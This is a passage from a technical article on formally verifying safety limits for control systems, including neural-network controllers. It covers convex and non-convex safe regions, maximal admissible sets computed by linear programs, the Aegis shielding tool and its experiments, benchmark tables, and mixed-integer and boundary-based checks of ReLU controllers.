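where σ is the size of the thrust divided by the mass. The lower bound is still convex and the upper bound no longer is. For example, full thrust gives a 1-tonne lander 1 unit of acceleration and a 2-tonne lander 0.5. The average is 0.75, but the midpoint in z corresponds to a mass of 1.41 tonnes, for which the limit is 0.71. The paper replaces both bounds with approximations around a reference trajectory to obtain a convex problem.

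Adding a coordinate can also make a region convex. Both landing papers handle the minimum thrust by introducing a variable that must be at least ‖T‖ and lie between the minimum and maximum thrust. The enlarged region is convex, but it contains T = 0, which the engine cannot deliver. This technique, called lossless convexification, works for planning because the optimiser minimises fuel use computed from the new variable, and under suitable conditions the best plan makes that variable equal to ‖T‖. A safety proof has to cover every permitted command, not just the best one, and using the enlarged region would count zero thrust as permitted.

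Athanasopoulos and Jungers (2015), in *Computing the domain of attraction of switching systems subject to non-convex constraints*, add coordinates in a more general way. They have in mind limits from obstacle avoidance and power electronics that take the form of polynomial inequalities. With two state variables, for example, one of their constraints is

x₂² + 6√2·x₁x₂ − 4x₁² ≤ 1.

If x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂² are treated as three new coordinates, the inequality is linear in them. A linear system also stays linear in these coordinates, because the products at the next step are linear combinations of the current products. The inequality and the dynamics then both have the form that linear programs need.

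However, most points in the new space do not correspond to any state. For example, averaging the points for the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives squares of ½ and ½ and a product x₁x₂ of 0, which no state can have, because two non-zero coordinates have a non-zero product. A linear program that checks the whole polyhedron includes such points and can fail because of them. In an example by Athanasopoulos and Jungers, the polyhedron fails the linear-programming test for invariance, which leaves open whether the original set is invariant. The number of coordinates also grows, since 12 state variables have 78 products of degree two.

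### Acceleration limits and the controller

Acceleration is often computed from the state and the command rather than included in the state. If both the model and the controller are linear, each acceleration is a fixed weighted sum of the state variables, so restricting it to an interval gives two linear inequalities. A pendulum's angular acceleration depends on the sine of its angle. Because the model is nonlinear, the states that satisfy a limit on this acceleration form a region with curved boundaries, even under a linear controller.

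A neural controller can make the limit non-convex with only two ReLU units. Suppose the state is a single number x and the acceleration is

a(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1).

As x grows from 0, the acceleration rises to 1 at x = 1 and then falls, passing 0 at x = 2. The limit |a| ≤ 0.5 permits x ≤ 0.5 and 1.5 ≤ x ≤ 2.5. The points 0.5 and 1.5 are both safe, but the acceleration at their midpoint is 1.

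Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, study a robot that steers between polytopic obstacles using a laser scanner and a ReLU network. Their solver searches over the on/off patterns of the network's ReLU units. If the model is linear, an acceleration limit becomes a set of linear inequalities for each pattern, so the safe states form a finite union of convex pieces, though the union itself may not be convex.

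The engineer can also make acceleration a state variable, as the cruise-control benchmark does for both cars. A limit on acceleration is then an interval, whatever the controller. The network's bends remain, but they now affect the rule that gives the next state.

### What the benchmarks contain

The limits in the eight Aegis systems are all intervals. The systems cover only five machines: a quadcopter, a cart with a pole, a pendulum, a self-driving car and a platoon of cars. Three of these machines appear in two versions.

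The same systems appear in earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, which has 15 main benchmarks. Most of the limits it specifies are rectangles or thresholds, such as a minimum blood glucose level or a maximum temperature in a data centre. It also includes a variant, not among the eight Aegis systems, in which the self-driving car must avoid an added obstacle, which normally puts a hole in the safe region. In this variant, the neural network failed in 203 of 1,000 runs, and the tool built a shield for it in 392 seconds.

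The 2026 competition offers a more varied sample, with 12 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Requirement | When it applies | Convex region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Gap of at least 10 + 1.4v | Whole run | Yes |
| TORA, a cart with a rotating arm | All four variables within ±2; for two other controllers, reach a box | Whole run; goal | Yes |
| Unicycle | Reach a box | Goal | Yes |
| VerticalCAS | More than 100 feet above or below | Whole run | No, two parts |
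| Single pendulum | Angle between 0 and 1 radian | From 0.5 s | Yes |
| Double pendulum | All four variables in a box | Whole run | Yes |
| Airplane | Sideways position and three angles within ±1 | Whole run | Yes |
| Attitude control | Stay out of a six-dimensional box | Whole run | No, hole |
| Quadrotor | Altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 | After settling | Yes |
| Spacecraft docking | Speed at most 0.2 + 2n·distance | Whole run | No, curved |
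| Navigation | Avoid a square obstacle, then reach a square goal | Whole run; goal | No, hole |
| Cart with a pole | Three variables within ±0.001 | From 8 s | Yes |

Eight of the 12 benchmarks use convex regions and four use non-convex ones. In four of the convex cases (the unicycle, single pendulum, quadrotor and cart with a pole), the region is a target that the system must reach and can start outside. The other eight benchmarks have a limit that applies throughout the run, and the safe region is convex in four of them and non-convex in four. Non-convex limits are therefore a normal part of the field's test problems, but researchers chose these problems to exercise their tools, so the even split is weak evidence of how often each shape occurs in industry.

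The non-convex benchmarks are not harder as a group, at least for the competition's four tools. One of them, CORA, settled every case of the non-convex VerticalCAS benchmark in under 0.3 seconds and non-convex attitude control in about 5 seconds. The quadrotor, whose safety constraint is a convex altitude interval, took CORA 33 seconds and another tool, CROWN-Reach, almost an hour. All four tools enclose the states that a system can reach within a limited time, between 0.4 and 40 seconds, and do not attempt to prove safety for all future time.

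The navigation benchmark separates the effect of the region from that of the controller by using two networks with the same layout and obstacle. CORA verified the network with standard training in 412 seconds and the one trained to account for state uncertainty in 2.3 seconds.

No tool solved the cart-pole or spacecraft docking problem for the full set of starting states. The cart-pole's required region is convex, but CORA verified the problem only after shrinking each starting range to 40 per cent of its width. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the cart-pole's frequent control steps cause the difficulty. They attribute the failure on docking to its nonlinear safety limit, but the individual tools' results suggest that the cause is imprecise estimates of the reachable states. CORA's estimate grows out of control over time. JuliaReach is too imprecise for the full problem but succeeds when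 the range of starting velocities is halved and the safety limit is unchanged.

The starting set leaves very little room for imprecision. Its fastest state moves at 0.396 m/s, less than 2 per cent below the limit of 0.403 m/s at the corner nearest the chief. Halving the starting velocities raises this margin to about 50 per cent. A 32-sided polygon in the velocity plane approximates the curved limit closely, lowering it by at most 0.5 per cent, and divides the unsafe region into 32 overlapping convex pieces.

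## Computing the maximal admissible set with linear programs

The inclusion test takes a set X as given, so an engineer must first find a set worth testing. For a linear closed loop, the best candidate is the maximal admissible set, because it contains every other invariant set inside the safe region. From any starting state outside this set, the loop eventually leaves the safe region. Gilbert and Tan (1991), in *Linear systems with state and control constraints*, showed how to compute the set. They call it the maximal output admissible set, since the limits may apply to an output calculated from the state, such as a weighted sum of an angle and a velocity. Shi and colleagues build Aegis on the same set.

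### Adding one step at a time

Let the closed loop send each state x to Mx, and let the safe region S be the polytope Hx ≤ h. The state after k steps is Mᵏx, which is safe exactly when HMᵏx ≤ h. The states x that satisfy these inequalities form the k-step preimage of S. For any k, this preimage needs no more inequalities than S.

The algorithm intersects these preimages one by one. The set Xₖ consists of the states that stay safe from step 0 to step k, so X₀ is S.

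1. Write down the inequalities for the next step, HMᵏ⁺¹x ≤ h.
2. For each of them, run the linear program of the inclusion test over Xₖ. If every state in Xₖ already satisfies the inequality, it is redundant.
3. If all the new inequalities are redundant, stop and return Xₖ. Otherwise add the others to Xₖ, which gives Xₖ₊₁, and repeat.

The algorithm stops once every state in Xₖ is also safe at step k + 1, and this one-step check guarantees safety for all time. For any state x in Xₖ, the successor Mx is then safe from step 0 to step k, so Mx also belongs to Xₖ. The set Xₖ is therefore invariant, and no larger set is safe, because every state outside Xₖ violates a limit by step k.

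A similar argument applies to single inequalities. If a row of H gives a redundant inequality at step k + 1, it also gives one at step k + 2, because every state in Xₖ₊₁ has its successor in Xₖ. The program can therefore drop that row from all later steps and solve fewer linear programs.

### An octagon inside a square

Suppose the safe region is the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, and each step of the loop turns the state by 45° and shrinks it to 0.9 of its length. The next state is

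Mx = (0.636(x₁ − x₂), 0.636(x₁ + x₂)).

The loop is stable, but the square is not invariant. The loop sends the corner (1, 1) to (0, 1.27), which is above the upper limit.

Step 1 requires both coordinates of Mx to lie between −1 and 1, which means |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 1.571 and |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1.571. The largest value of x₁ + x₂ over the square is 2, so the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.571 is not redundant, and by symmetry neither are the other three. The four inequalities cut off the square's corners and leave an octagon.

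After two steps, the state has turned by 90° and shrunk to 0.81 of its original length. Safety at step 2 therefore requires |x₁| ≤ 1.235 and |x₂| ≤ 1.235. Every state in the octagon already satisfies this, so the algorithm stops after eight linear programs. The octagon has an area of about 3.63, so the loop stays safe forever when starting from 91 per cent of the square.

We can check the last step without a solver, using the weights from the inclusion test. Multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by its weight, 0.81, gives 0.81x₁ ≤ 0.81, which implies the required 0.81x₁ ≤ 1.

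### Why the algorithm stops

Gilbert and Tan proved that the algorithm stops under three conditions. Ossareh and Kolmanovsky (2023) restate them in *On Complexity Bounds for the Maximal Admissible Set of Linear Time-Invariant Systems*: the loop is asymptotically stable, so every trajectory converges to the equilibrium; the output limits form a polytope with the equilibrium in its interior; and the system is observable, meaning that the outputs over time determine the whole state. The maximal admissible set is then a polytope defined by finitely many inequalities.

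The reason is easiest to see when the limits apply directly to the state. The equilibrium is in the interior of the safe region, so some ball around it is entirely safe. Because the region is also bounded, a stable linear loop brings every safe state into that ball within a fixed number of steps and keeps it there. Applying the limits at later steps therefore excludes no more starting states.

Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, turn this argument into an explicit bound. Suppose that after q steps the distance from the equilibrium is at most cρ^q times what it was, with ρ < 1. Let β be the largest distance of any safe state from the equilibrium and ε the radius of a safe ball around it. For a loop without disturbances and a bounded safe region, X_(q−1) is the maximal admissible set for every q ≥ 1 that satisfies

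cρ^q·β < ε.

In the octagon example, c = 1, ρ = 0.9, β = √2 and ε = 1. The smallest such q is 4, so the bound guarantees that the algorithm stops by X₃, but it already stops at X₁. If the shrinking factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the bound rises to X₃₄, but the algorithm still stops at X₁ because the rotation maps the square back onto itself after two steps.

Observability matters when the limits leave some directions unrestricted. If the pendulum's specification restricted only the angle, the safe region would be an infinite strip with no largest distance β. But under the step rule the next angle is η + 0.01ω, and since both η and this next angle must lie within 30°, the velocity can't exceed 6,000°/s in either direction. X₁ is therefore bounded, and the argument can start from X₁.

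An equilibrium on the edge of the safe region can keep the algorithm running forever. Suppose a loop multiplies x₁ by 0.9 and x₂ by 0.5 at each step, and the safe region is the part of the square where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Step k then adds the constraint x₂ ≥ −1.8ᵏx₁. The state (−0.1, 1) satisfies this for k = 3 but not for k = 4. States with a negative x₁ closer to zero satisfy the constraint for more steps, but all of them eventually violate it, so the algorithm keeps removing states and never terminates. Such constraints arise when the target state lies on the boundary of the safe region, as for a robot that must come to rest against a wall without pushing past it.

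Adjustable set-points cause the same difficulty, because an operator may choose one that lies exactly on a limit. Ossareh and Kolmanovsky keep every set-point a small fraction ε inside the limits so that the algorithm stops, though perhaps after many more steps. For the octagon loop, their bound on the last step whose constraints matter rises from 3 to 35 when the margin is 5 per cent.

### How many linear programs it takes

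A loop that settles slowly usually needs more steps. Suppose a loop rotates the state and halves its length every second. A state at the corner of a square centered at the origin then takes half a second to get as close to the origin as the sides are, which is 50 steps at a sampling period of 0.01 seconds but only five at 0.1 seconds. Ossareh and Kolmanovsky point out this link between the sampling rate and the number of steps. A longer sampling period reduces the computation but weakens the proof, which covers only the sampled moments.

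They also describe a way to avoid the linear programs. A power of M can always be written as a weighted sum of lower powers. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1 and the limits are symmetric, the constraints at that step follow from earlier ones. In the octagon example, four steps turn the state by 180° and shrink it to 0.656 of its length, so M⁴x = −0.656x. If x is in the square, so is −0.656x, so no step from the fourth onwards can add a new constraint.

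Ossareh and Kolmanovsky tested this bound on 16,000 random stable systems with up to eight state variables, one output and symmetric limits. The bound was exact for at least half of them and never worse than a second bound they derived from ellipsoids. With the bound, an engineer can write down all the inequalities at once, although some of them will be redundant.

The number of inequalities grows faster if the model is uncertain. Wang and Axehill allow M to be any of several matrices and to change at every step. With two matrices and a square safe region, there are 2¹⁰ possible sequences over ten steps, so step 10 alone can add as many as 4,096 inequalities instead of four. One of their alternatives produces the same sets with much less computation by going back a single step from the current set each time. If that set has 30 inequalities left after the program removes the redundant ones,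 the next set needs at most 2 × 30 + 4 = 64.

### Where convexity enters

The definition of the maximal admissible set does not itself require convexity. The union of all invariant sets inside a safe region is invariant, because each state in the union belongs to an invariant set that also contains the state's successor. A largest invariant set therefore exists for a safe region of any shape. Wang and Axehill prove this in general, including for loops with disturbances and uncertain matrices.

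The stopping rule does not need convexity either. The proof that Xₖ is invariant once another step leaves it unchanged does not depend on the shape of S, and the bound on the number of steps uses only a safe ball around the equilibrium and a maximum distance from it. Both still exist when there is a pillar away from the equilibrium. In a linear loop, a convex safe region guarantees that the maximal admissible set is convex, because the trajectory from the midpoint of two states runs halfway between their trajectories and so stays in the region if both of them do.

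The position of the equilibrium matters more than the shape of the safe region. In the earlier pendulum example, the sensor fails within 5° of the vertical. Any stable loop that brings the rod to rest upright takes every starting state into this forbidden strip, so the maximal admissible set is empty. This agrees with Wang and Axehill's general condition that, for a stable linear loop without disturbances and a closed safe region, the set is non-empty exactly when the equilibrium is safe.

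The redundancy test needs convexity because a linear program can maximise over Xₖ only if Xₖ is defined by inequalities that all hold together. If S has a hole, each step adds another forbidden polytope, the set of states that will hit the obstacle at that step. This polytope is redundant if earlier forbidden polytopes already cover the part of it within the outer limits. Checking this is a coverage problem, a type of problem that is coNP-hard in general.

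An engineer can skip the redundancy test, however, if Wang and Axehill's bound gives the number of steps in advance. With q steps, m convex obstacles and a convex set of starting states, checking that no start ever leads into an obstacle then takes q × m feasibility tests. The outer limits still need their usual inclusion tests. The shortcut with M⁴x = −0.656x is less robust, because it relies on the square containing every shrunken and reflected copy of its states. If the square had a hole, −0.656x might fall into it. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* (2019) keeps a redundancy test for a class of non-convex constraints but replaces the linear programs with a harder kind of convex problem. Its algorithm also stops after finitely many steps.

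### How Aegis builds a shield

Aegis uses the maximal admissible set both to design a controller and to check it. It produces a very short shield. At each step, the shield calculates a linear command Kx, a fixed weighted sum of the state variables, and compares it with the network's command. If the two differ by more than a threshold λ, the shield sends the linear command. Otherwise it sends the network's command. Aegis therefore has to find K and λ.

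Aegis builds its linear model of the dynamics by moving each state variable and each command slightly up and down, recording how the system's rate of change responds, and taking the slope. This requires only the inputs and outputs of a simulator.

The first candidate for K comes from a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design method. The weights in K minimise the sum, over all future steps, of a penalty on the square of the state's distance from its target and a penalty on the square of the command. This sum does not include the safety limits, so the resulting controller may exceed them on its way to the target.

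Aegis then uses linear programs to compute the maximal admissible set of the linear loop and checks whether the set contains all the starting states. A starting state outside the set is a counterexample, and Aegis uses it to improve K. It simulates the linear policy from that state with slightly larger and smaller weights, then moves K in the direction that increases the reward from the network's training environment. Shi and colleagues chose to increase this reward rather than imitate the network because the network may be unsafe. Aegis recomputes the set after each round and stops once no counterexample remains.

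This search is not guaranteed to succeed. The inequality for step k contains the k-th power of a matrix that depends on K, so the weights are multiplied together up to k times, and finding K is a non-convex optimisation problem even when the safe region is convex. Shi and colleagues guarantee a safe policy only if the set is computable and the search converges, which happened in all their experiments.

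To choose the threshold, Aegis runs the network and the linear policy together in simulation. It scores each threshold by

log(V + 1) − N/(I + 1),

where V is the number of violations, I the number of interventions and N the number of interventions that were necessary to prevent a violation. Lower scores are better. Since each score requires many simulated runs, Aegis uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a cheap statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next threshold to try.

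This score can rank a threshold that allows a violation above one that allows none. Suppose one threshold allows no violations but only 20 per cent of its interventions are necessary, while another allows one violation and 95 per cent of its interventions are necessary. With natural logarithms, their scores are about −0.20 and 0.69 − 0.95 = −0.26, and the lower score is better.

For the 30-degree pendulum, Shi and colleagues report that the first policy fails from the state with η = 20 and ω = 20, and that a slightly different K repairs it. Their printed numbers do not support this account. The matrix of their linear model has the rows (1.9027, −1) and (1, 0), and the command is added to the first row. If the matrix gives rates of change, as in their equations, one of the two variables still passes 30 after about half a second under the refined policy of −1.9126η + 0.9889ω. If it gives the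 next state directly, both policies keep the whole safe square invariant, so the starting state was never a counterexample. Their formula for the maximal admissible set also intersects forward images of the safe region where it should intersect preimages. These may be errors only in the write-up, since an existing software library, pyMPC, does the computation, but a reader cannot check the pendulum proof from the printed numbers.

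### Why Aegis asks for a convex region

Shi and colleagues' tool, Aegis, is restricted to convex regions because of how it computes the maximal admissible set, though they attribute the restriction to linear programming. Aegis stores the safe region as one list of inequalities that must all hold, and its redundancy test maximises subject to those inequalities. Such a list cannot describe a region with a hole.

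Convexity also simplifies the search for counterexamples. If the starting states form a box and the maximal admissible set is convex, the set contains the whole box if it contains the corners. With two state variables, Aegis would need to check only the four corners. If the set had a hole, all four corners could be safe while a state in the middle of the box led into an obstacle. The feasibility tests for obstacles would detect such a state, but Aegis does not include them.

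### What the experiments measured

Shi and colleagues tested Aegis on eight systems, running 1,000 episodes of 5,000 steps on each. They compared it with Zhu and colleagues' tool, which they call VRL. VRL's shields evaluate a degree-four polynomial at every step. The table gives counts per 1,000 episodes.

| System | Violations by the network alone | Interventions by VRL | Interventions by Aegis |
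|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 296 | 232 |
| Pendulum, 1 m | 41 | 50 | 45 |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m | 166 | 211 | 120 |
| Cart with a pole, smaller network | 47 | 1,941 | 1,133 |
| Cart with a pole, larger network | 96 | 826 | 690 |
| Self-driving car, 2 m limit | 35 | 147 | 127 |
| Self-driving car, 1.5 m limit | 60 | 292 | 139 |
| Platoon of four cars | 7 | 18 | 17 |
| Average | 79 | 473 | 313 |

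Both tools eliminated violations in every system. Aegis intervened less often in all eight, though the first cart-pole system accounts for almost two thirds of the total difference. Without that system, VRL averages 263 interventions and Aegis 196, and the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.3. The counts also depend on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues reported 414 interventions for their own shield on the 30-degree pendulum, while VRL needed only 50 in this comparison.

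The shields differ more clearly in running time and memory. Aegis shields added 1.28 seconds of running time on average and used 0.85 MB of memory. VRL shields added 2.76 seconds and used 3.34 MB, or 2.2 times the added time and 3.9 times the memory. One would expect this from the formulas, since a polynomial of degree four in the platoon's seven state variables has up to 330 coefficients, whereas a linear policy needs seven for each command. Shi and colleagues also tried VRL with polynomials of degree one, which would have used as little time and memory as Aegis, but it found no safe shield.

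Building a shield took Aegis 112 seconds on average and VRL 337 seconds. Aegis's time hardly changed between networks with 0.4 million and 7 million neurons, because the linear programs do not involve the network.

The shields made the systems slower to settle. On average, the networks reached a steady state in 13.3 steps alone and 23.6 with Aegis, while the linear policies alone took 25.1. This slowdown is hard to reconcile with the intervention counts. Aegis intervened less than once every three episodes on average, so each intervention would have had to add more than 30 steps. Perhaps the settling times come from runs that began in more difficult states.

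Two further experiments each removed one part of Aegis. When the linear policy was an unrefined linear-quadratic regulator, the average number of violations rose from 0 to 43 per 1,000 episodes. When Aegis picked the threshold at random, the average rose to 117, more than the 79 for the networks with no shield, even though the linear policy behind this shield had passed the safety check.

### What the linear programs prove

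The check proves only that no starting state ever leads out of the safe region when the linear policy alone controls the linear model. However, the system that Shi and colleagues tested follows the real dynamics, and nearly all of its commands come from the network.

The proof does not cover the switching rule. The shield compares two commands but never checks whether the next state stays in the maximal admissible set. With a loose threshold, the network can push the state out of this set through a series of commands that each pass this comparison. The linear policy's guarantee then no longer applies when it takes over. A random threshold can therefore be dangerous even with a safe linear policy.

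The zero violations are thus a measurement, so the usual upper bound on the violation rate, about 0.3 per cent after 1,000 runs without a violation, applies to each system. Shi and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and reported averages. If none of the repeats had a violation and all of them tested the same shield, the bound would fall to about 0.03 per cent.

They also measured how well the linear models match the real dynamics. Over 5,000 steps, the mean squared error averaged 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ across the eight systems, which they take as evidence that linearisation does no harm. But if these runs settled as fast as those in the other experiments, almost all of the 5,000 steps were near the steady state, where a linear model is most accurate. A safety proof depends on the model's error near the limits, which a small average error does not bound.

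### Treating the network as a disturbance

The same linear programs could also cover the switching rule. The shield replaces any command that differs from Kx by more than λ, so the command that reaches the system is always within λ of Kx. On the linear model, the shielded system therefore behaves like the linear loop with an unknown, bounded disturbance. Wang and Axehill's version of the algorithm handles this case. It reduces each limit by the largest total effect that disturbances could have by that step, then runs the same redundancy tests.

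Suppose a disturbance can shift each coordinate in the octagon example by up to 0.05 at every step. At step 1, both coordinates of Mx must then stay within 0.95 instead of 1, so the requirement becomes |x₁ ± x₂| ≤ 1.493. By step 2, the two disturbances can add up to 0.114, which leaves a limit of 0.886 and requires |x₁| and |x₂| to be at most 1.094. This requirement is again redundant, so the algorithm stops at a slightly smaller octagon with area 3.49. No sequence of such disturbances can drive the state out of this octagon.

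If the starting states of an Aegis system lie within a set computed this way, the shield is safe on the linear model with any network. Shi and colleagues do not make this check. An engineer who did could choose the largest threshold that passes, without using simulations to tune it. That threshold would probably be smaller than the one Aegis finds, because it has to allow for the worst possible network, and the shield would then intervene more often.

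Linearisation errors can enter the calculation in the same way if they have a known bound over the whole safe region. For the pendulum, the main error comes from replacing the sine of the angle with the angle itself, in radians. Within the 30-degree limit, the two differ by at most 0.024.

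## When the controller in the loop is a neural network

The linear programs in Aegis check only a linear policy, and treating the network as a disturbance means allowing for the worst possible disturbance. Checking the actual network can give a less conservative result, and may show that the network needs no shield. This is harder because a single matrix no longer describes the closed loop.

### One region at a time

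A ReLU network is affine on each of the convex regions whose boundaries are where units switch on or off. If the plant model is linear, the next state from a state x in region j is Mⱼx + cⱼ, where Mⱼ and cⱼ depend on the region.

The inclusion test for linear loops still works on the part of a polytope X that lies in one region. If X has F inequalities and touches R regions, checking whether X is invariant takes R × F linear programs. Ferlez and Shoukry's bound implies that R stays manageable when the network has few inputs.

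Many tools check corners instead, because an affine map sends a polytope into a convex set exactly when it sends the polytope's corners there. The corners belong to the polytope, so one direction is immediate. For the other, write any point x of the polytope as a weighted average of its corners, x = λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. An affine map preserves such averages:

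Mx + c = λ₁(Mv₁ + c) + … + λₖ(Mvₖ + c)

If every Mvᵢ + c lies in a convex set, so does their average.

This argument can fail in two ways. If the network is not affine over the whole polytope, it does not preserve averages, so the program has to split the polytope into pieces on which the network is affine. If an obstacle leaves a hole in the target set, the average of two permitted points may fall inside it, so the program needs a separate feasibility test for each obstacle. In high dimensions, linear programs have an advantage over checking corners because a box has far more corners than inequalities.

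### A convex limit with a disconnected answer

For a linear loop, a convex safe region guarantees a convex maximal admissible set. A single ReLU unit can break this rule. Suppose the state is one number x, the safe region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and each step adds the command u to x. The controller is

u = 1.2 − 2·max(0, x).

When x ≤ 0, the unit is off and the next state is x + 1.2. When x ≥ 0, the unit is on and the next state is 1.2 − x. In both cases, the next state equals 1.2 − |x|.

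Checking only the endpoints of the safe interval finds no violation, because −1 and 1 both move to 0.2. However, 0 moves to 1.2, which is unsafe. The network's slope changes at 0, so splitting the interval there makes 0 an endpoint of both halves, and checking the endpoints then finds the violation.

The algorithm for the maximal admissible set can treat each half separately:

1. From −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, the next state is x + 1.2, which is at most 1 when x ≤ −0.2. This leaves [−1, −0.2].
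2. From 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the next state is 1.2 − x, which is at most 1 when x ≥ 0.2. This leaves [0.2, 1].
3. The loop sends both remaining pieces into [0.2, 1], so another step removes nothing and the algorithm stops.

The maximal admissible set is therefore [−1, −0.2] ∪ [0.2, 1], which is disconnected even though the safe region is an interval. Trajectories starting at −0.5 and 0.5 stay safe forever, but one starting at their midpoint, 0, does not. Every state in the left piece moves to the right piece, so a tool that searches for a convex invariant set can certify at most [0.2, 1] and would miss half of the safe starting states.

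The effect in this example depends on the long time step. If u is the rate of change of x and the step is 0.1, the next state is x + 0.1u, which is at most 0.92, and the whole interval is invariant. But with two state variables, the effect can persist however short the step. Suppose p is constant, q changes at the rate u, and both must stay between −1 and 1. Four ReLU units can compute the controller u = 1.5 − |p| − q. Then q settles towards 1.5 − |p|, which is within the limit only if |p| ≥ 0.5. The maximal admissible set therefore consists of two separate rectangles, even in continuous time.

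### How the network and the specification combine

In both examples, the network is the only source of non-convexity. A hole in the safe region is another possible source, and either can occur without the other. To compare them, we forbid 0.4 < x < 0.5 in the one-unit example, then replace the controller with one that does not bend, u = 1.2 − 2x. The table gives the number of separate pieces in the maximal admissible set.

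| Controller | Safe region [−1, 1] | Same region with the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Affine, u = 1.2 − 2x | 1 | 3 |
| One ReLU unit, u = 1.2 − 2·max(0, x) | 2 | 6 |

With the affine controller and no obstacle, the maximal admissible set is [0.2, 1]. The obstacle removes the states between 0.4 and 0.5, and also those between 0.7 and 0.8 because they move into it, leaving three pieces. The ReLU controller sends x and −x to the same next state, so each piece gains a mirror image.

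A neural controller also multiplies the number of linear programs needed to check a convex candidate set. If F inequalities define the outer limits and there are m convex obstacles, one step takes up to R × (F + m) programs. For the pendulum and a single layer of 64 units, R is at most 2,081, so checking the four limits takes up to 8,324 programs, and adding three obstacles raises this to 14,567. A linear controller needs 4 programs without the obstacles and 7 with them. In this example, the network multiplies the maximum number of programs by about 2,000, while the obstacles less than double it.

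Obstacles take more computation to handle when a program works backwards over many steps. In a linear loop, the states that enter a convex obstacle after exactly j steps form one convex set, but with a network they can form up to Rʲ convex sets. In the one-unit example, the states that enter the obstacle in one step form two intervals, one on each side of 0. Hybrid zonotopes, which use 0/1 variables to describe many polytopes at once, can store these sets compactly.

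### A 0/1 variable for each ReLU unit

A program does not have to list the regions if the solver can choose which units are on. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, use a mixed-integer program for this. For a unit with input y and output z = max(0, y), they introduce a variable t that must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

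- z ≥ y and z ≤ y + M·t
- z ≥ 0 and z ≤ M·(1 − t)

If t = 0, the first line forces z = y, and the second then requires y ≥ 0, so the unit is on. If t = 1, the second line forces z = 0, and the first then requires y ≤ 0, so the unit is off. All four inequalities are linear and must hold together, so the "or" comes only from the choice between t = 0 and t = 1.

In the one-unit example, y = x and M can be 1. The program maximises the next state, x + 1.2 − 2z, over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. With t = 1, the next state is x + 1.2 for x ≤ 0, and with t = 0 it is 1.2 − x for x ≥ 0. Both have a maximum of 1.2 at x = 0, which is greater than 1, so the interval is not invariant.

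Karg and Lucia require the constant M to exceed the largest output of any unit, but M must also be at least as large as the absolute value of the most negative input. With M = 0.5, the program above would cover only states between −0.5 and 0.5 and omit the rest without warning, so a proof based on it would not establish that the controller is safe.

Karg and Lucia check whether a polytope is invariant by solving one mixed-integer program for each of its inequalities. They include k copies of the network in the program to look k steps ahead. Their example has two state variables, both limited to ±5, and a command limited to ±1. The network has one layer of ten units and imitates a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each time step. They add two small layers that clip the command to its limits, and adjust the output weights so that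 the network matches a linear-quadratic regulator near the equilibrium.

The one-step programs prove that a ten-sided polygon of starting states is invariant, so the loop stays safe forever. The six-step programs prove that every trajectory from this polygon reaches a small set around the equilibrium, where the controller is linear and stable. Karg and Lucia's printed matrix rotates the state by one radian per step, which describes an oscillator, although they call the system a double integrator (a mass whose acceleration is the command).

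The paper uses a convex safe region, but a convex obstacle would need no additional 0/1 variables, because testing whether the next state can lie inside the obstacle only adds linear constraints on that state.

The main obstacle to this method is the number of units. Ten units have 1,024 on/off patterns, although at most 56 can occur in a single layer with two inputs, because ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions. Everett notes that the exact problem is NP-complete and often takes too long to solve for networks of reasonable size. Most tools therefore use a relaxation, which replaces the graph of max(0, y) with a convex set around it. If y lies between −1 and 1, the usual choice is the triangle between the graph and the line joining its ends. At y = 0, this triangle allows outputs up to 0.5, when the true output is 0. Narrowing the range of y to between −0.1 and 0.1 reduces the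 maximum error to 0.05.

Splitting the inputs into small cells makes a relaxation more accurate. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) describes an early method of this kind. The method divides the network's inputs into boxes, uses linear programs to bound the outputs for each box, and from these bounds estimates the states that the loop can reach within a limited time. It uses the safety specification only at the end, to check whether these states overlap the unsafe region, so the safe region can have holes.

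### Checking only the boundary

In continuous time, a state cannot leave a closed set without crossing its boundary. By Nagumo's theorem, the set is invariant exactly when the velocity at every boundary point is directed inwards or along the boundary. Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, apply the theorem to linear systems controlled by ReLU-type networks. They can then ignore regions of the network that do not touch the boundary.

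The method cuts each face of the outer polytope wherever the network's slope changes, so the velocity ẋ is an affine function of the state on each piece. If aᵢ is the outward direction of face i, the condition is aᵢ·ẋ ≤ 0. This inequality is linear on each piece, so checking it at the corners is enough. For a polytopic obstacle, aᵢ points out of the obstacle and the condition becomes aᵢ·ẋ ≥ 0. The corner test still works because the obstacle's faces are convex, even though the region around it is not.

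The corners of an obstacle do not add another "or" to the specification. A state at a corner, where two faces meet, stays outside if it moves away from either face. But points next to the corner touch only one face and must move away from that face. Since the velocity changes continuously, both conditions must also hold at the corner.

The one-unit example shows why the method needs continuous time. If x changes at the rate u, its velocity is 1.2 at x = −1 and −0.8 at x = 1. Both point inwards, so the interval passes the test and is invariant. With a time step of 1, the same controller can make the state jump from 0 to 1.2, outside the interval, without the state ever being at the boundary.

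Jouret and colleagues used a 2016 laptop to measure how the running time grows on two systems. One is a velocity-controlled robot that moves in a square with two obstacles. The other is a row of wagons connected by springs, with two state variables per wagon.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers × units per layer | Regions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2 | 2 × 16 | 125 | 28 |
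| Robot | 2 | 2 × 256 | 1,835 | 4,541 |
| Robot | 2 | 8 × 32 | 862 | 1,185 |
| Wagons | 2 | 2 × 8 | 37 | 6 |
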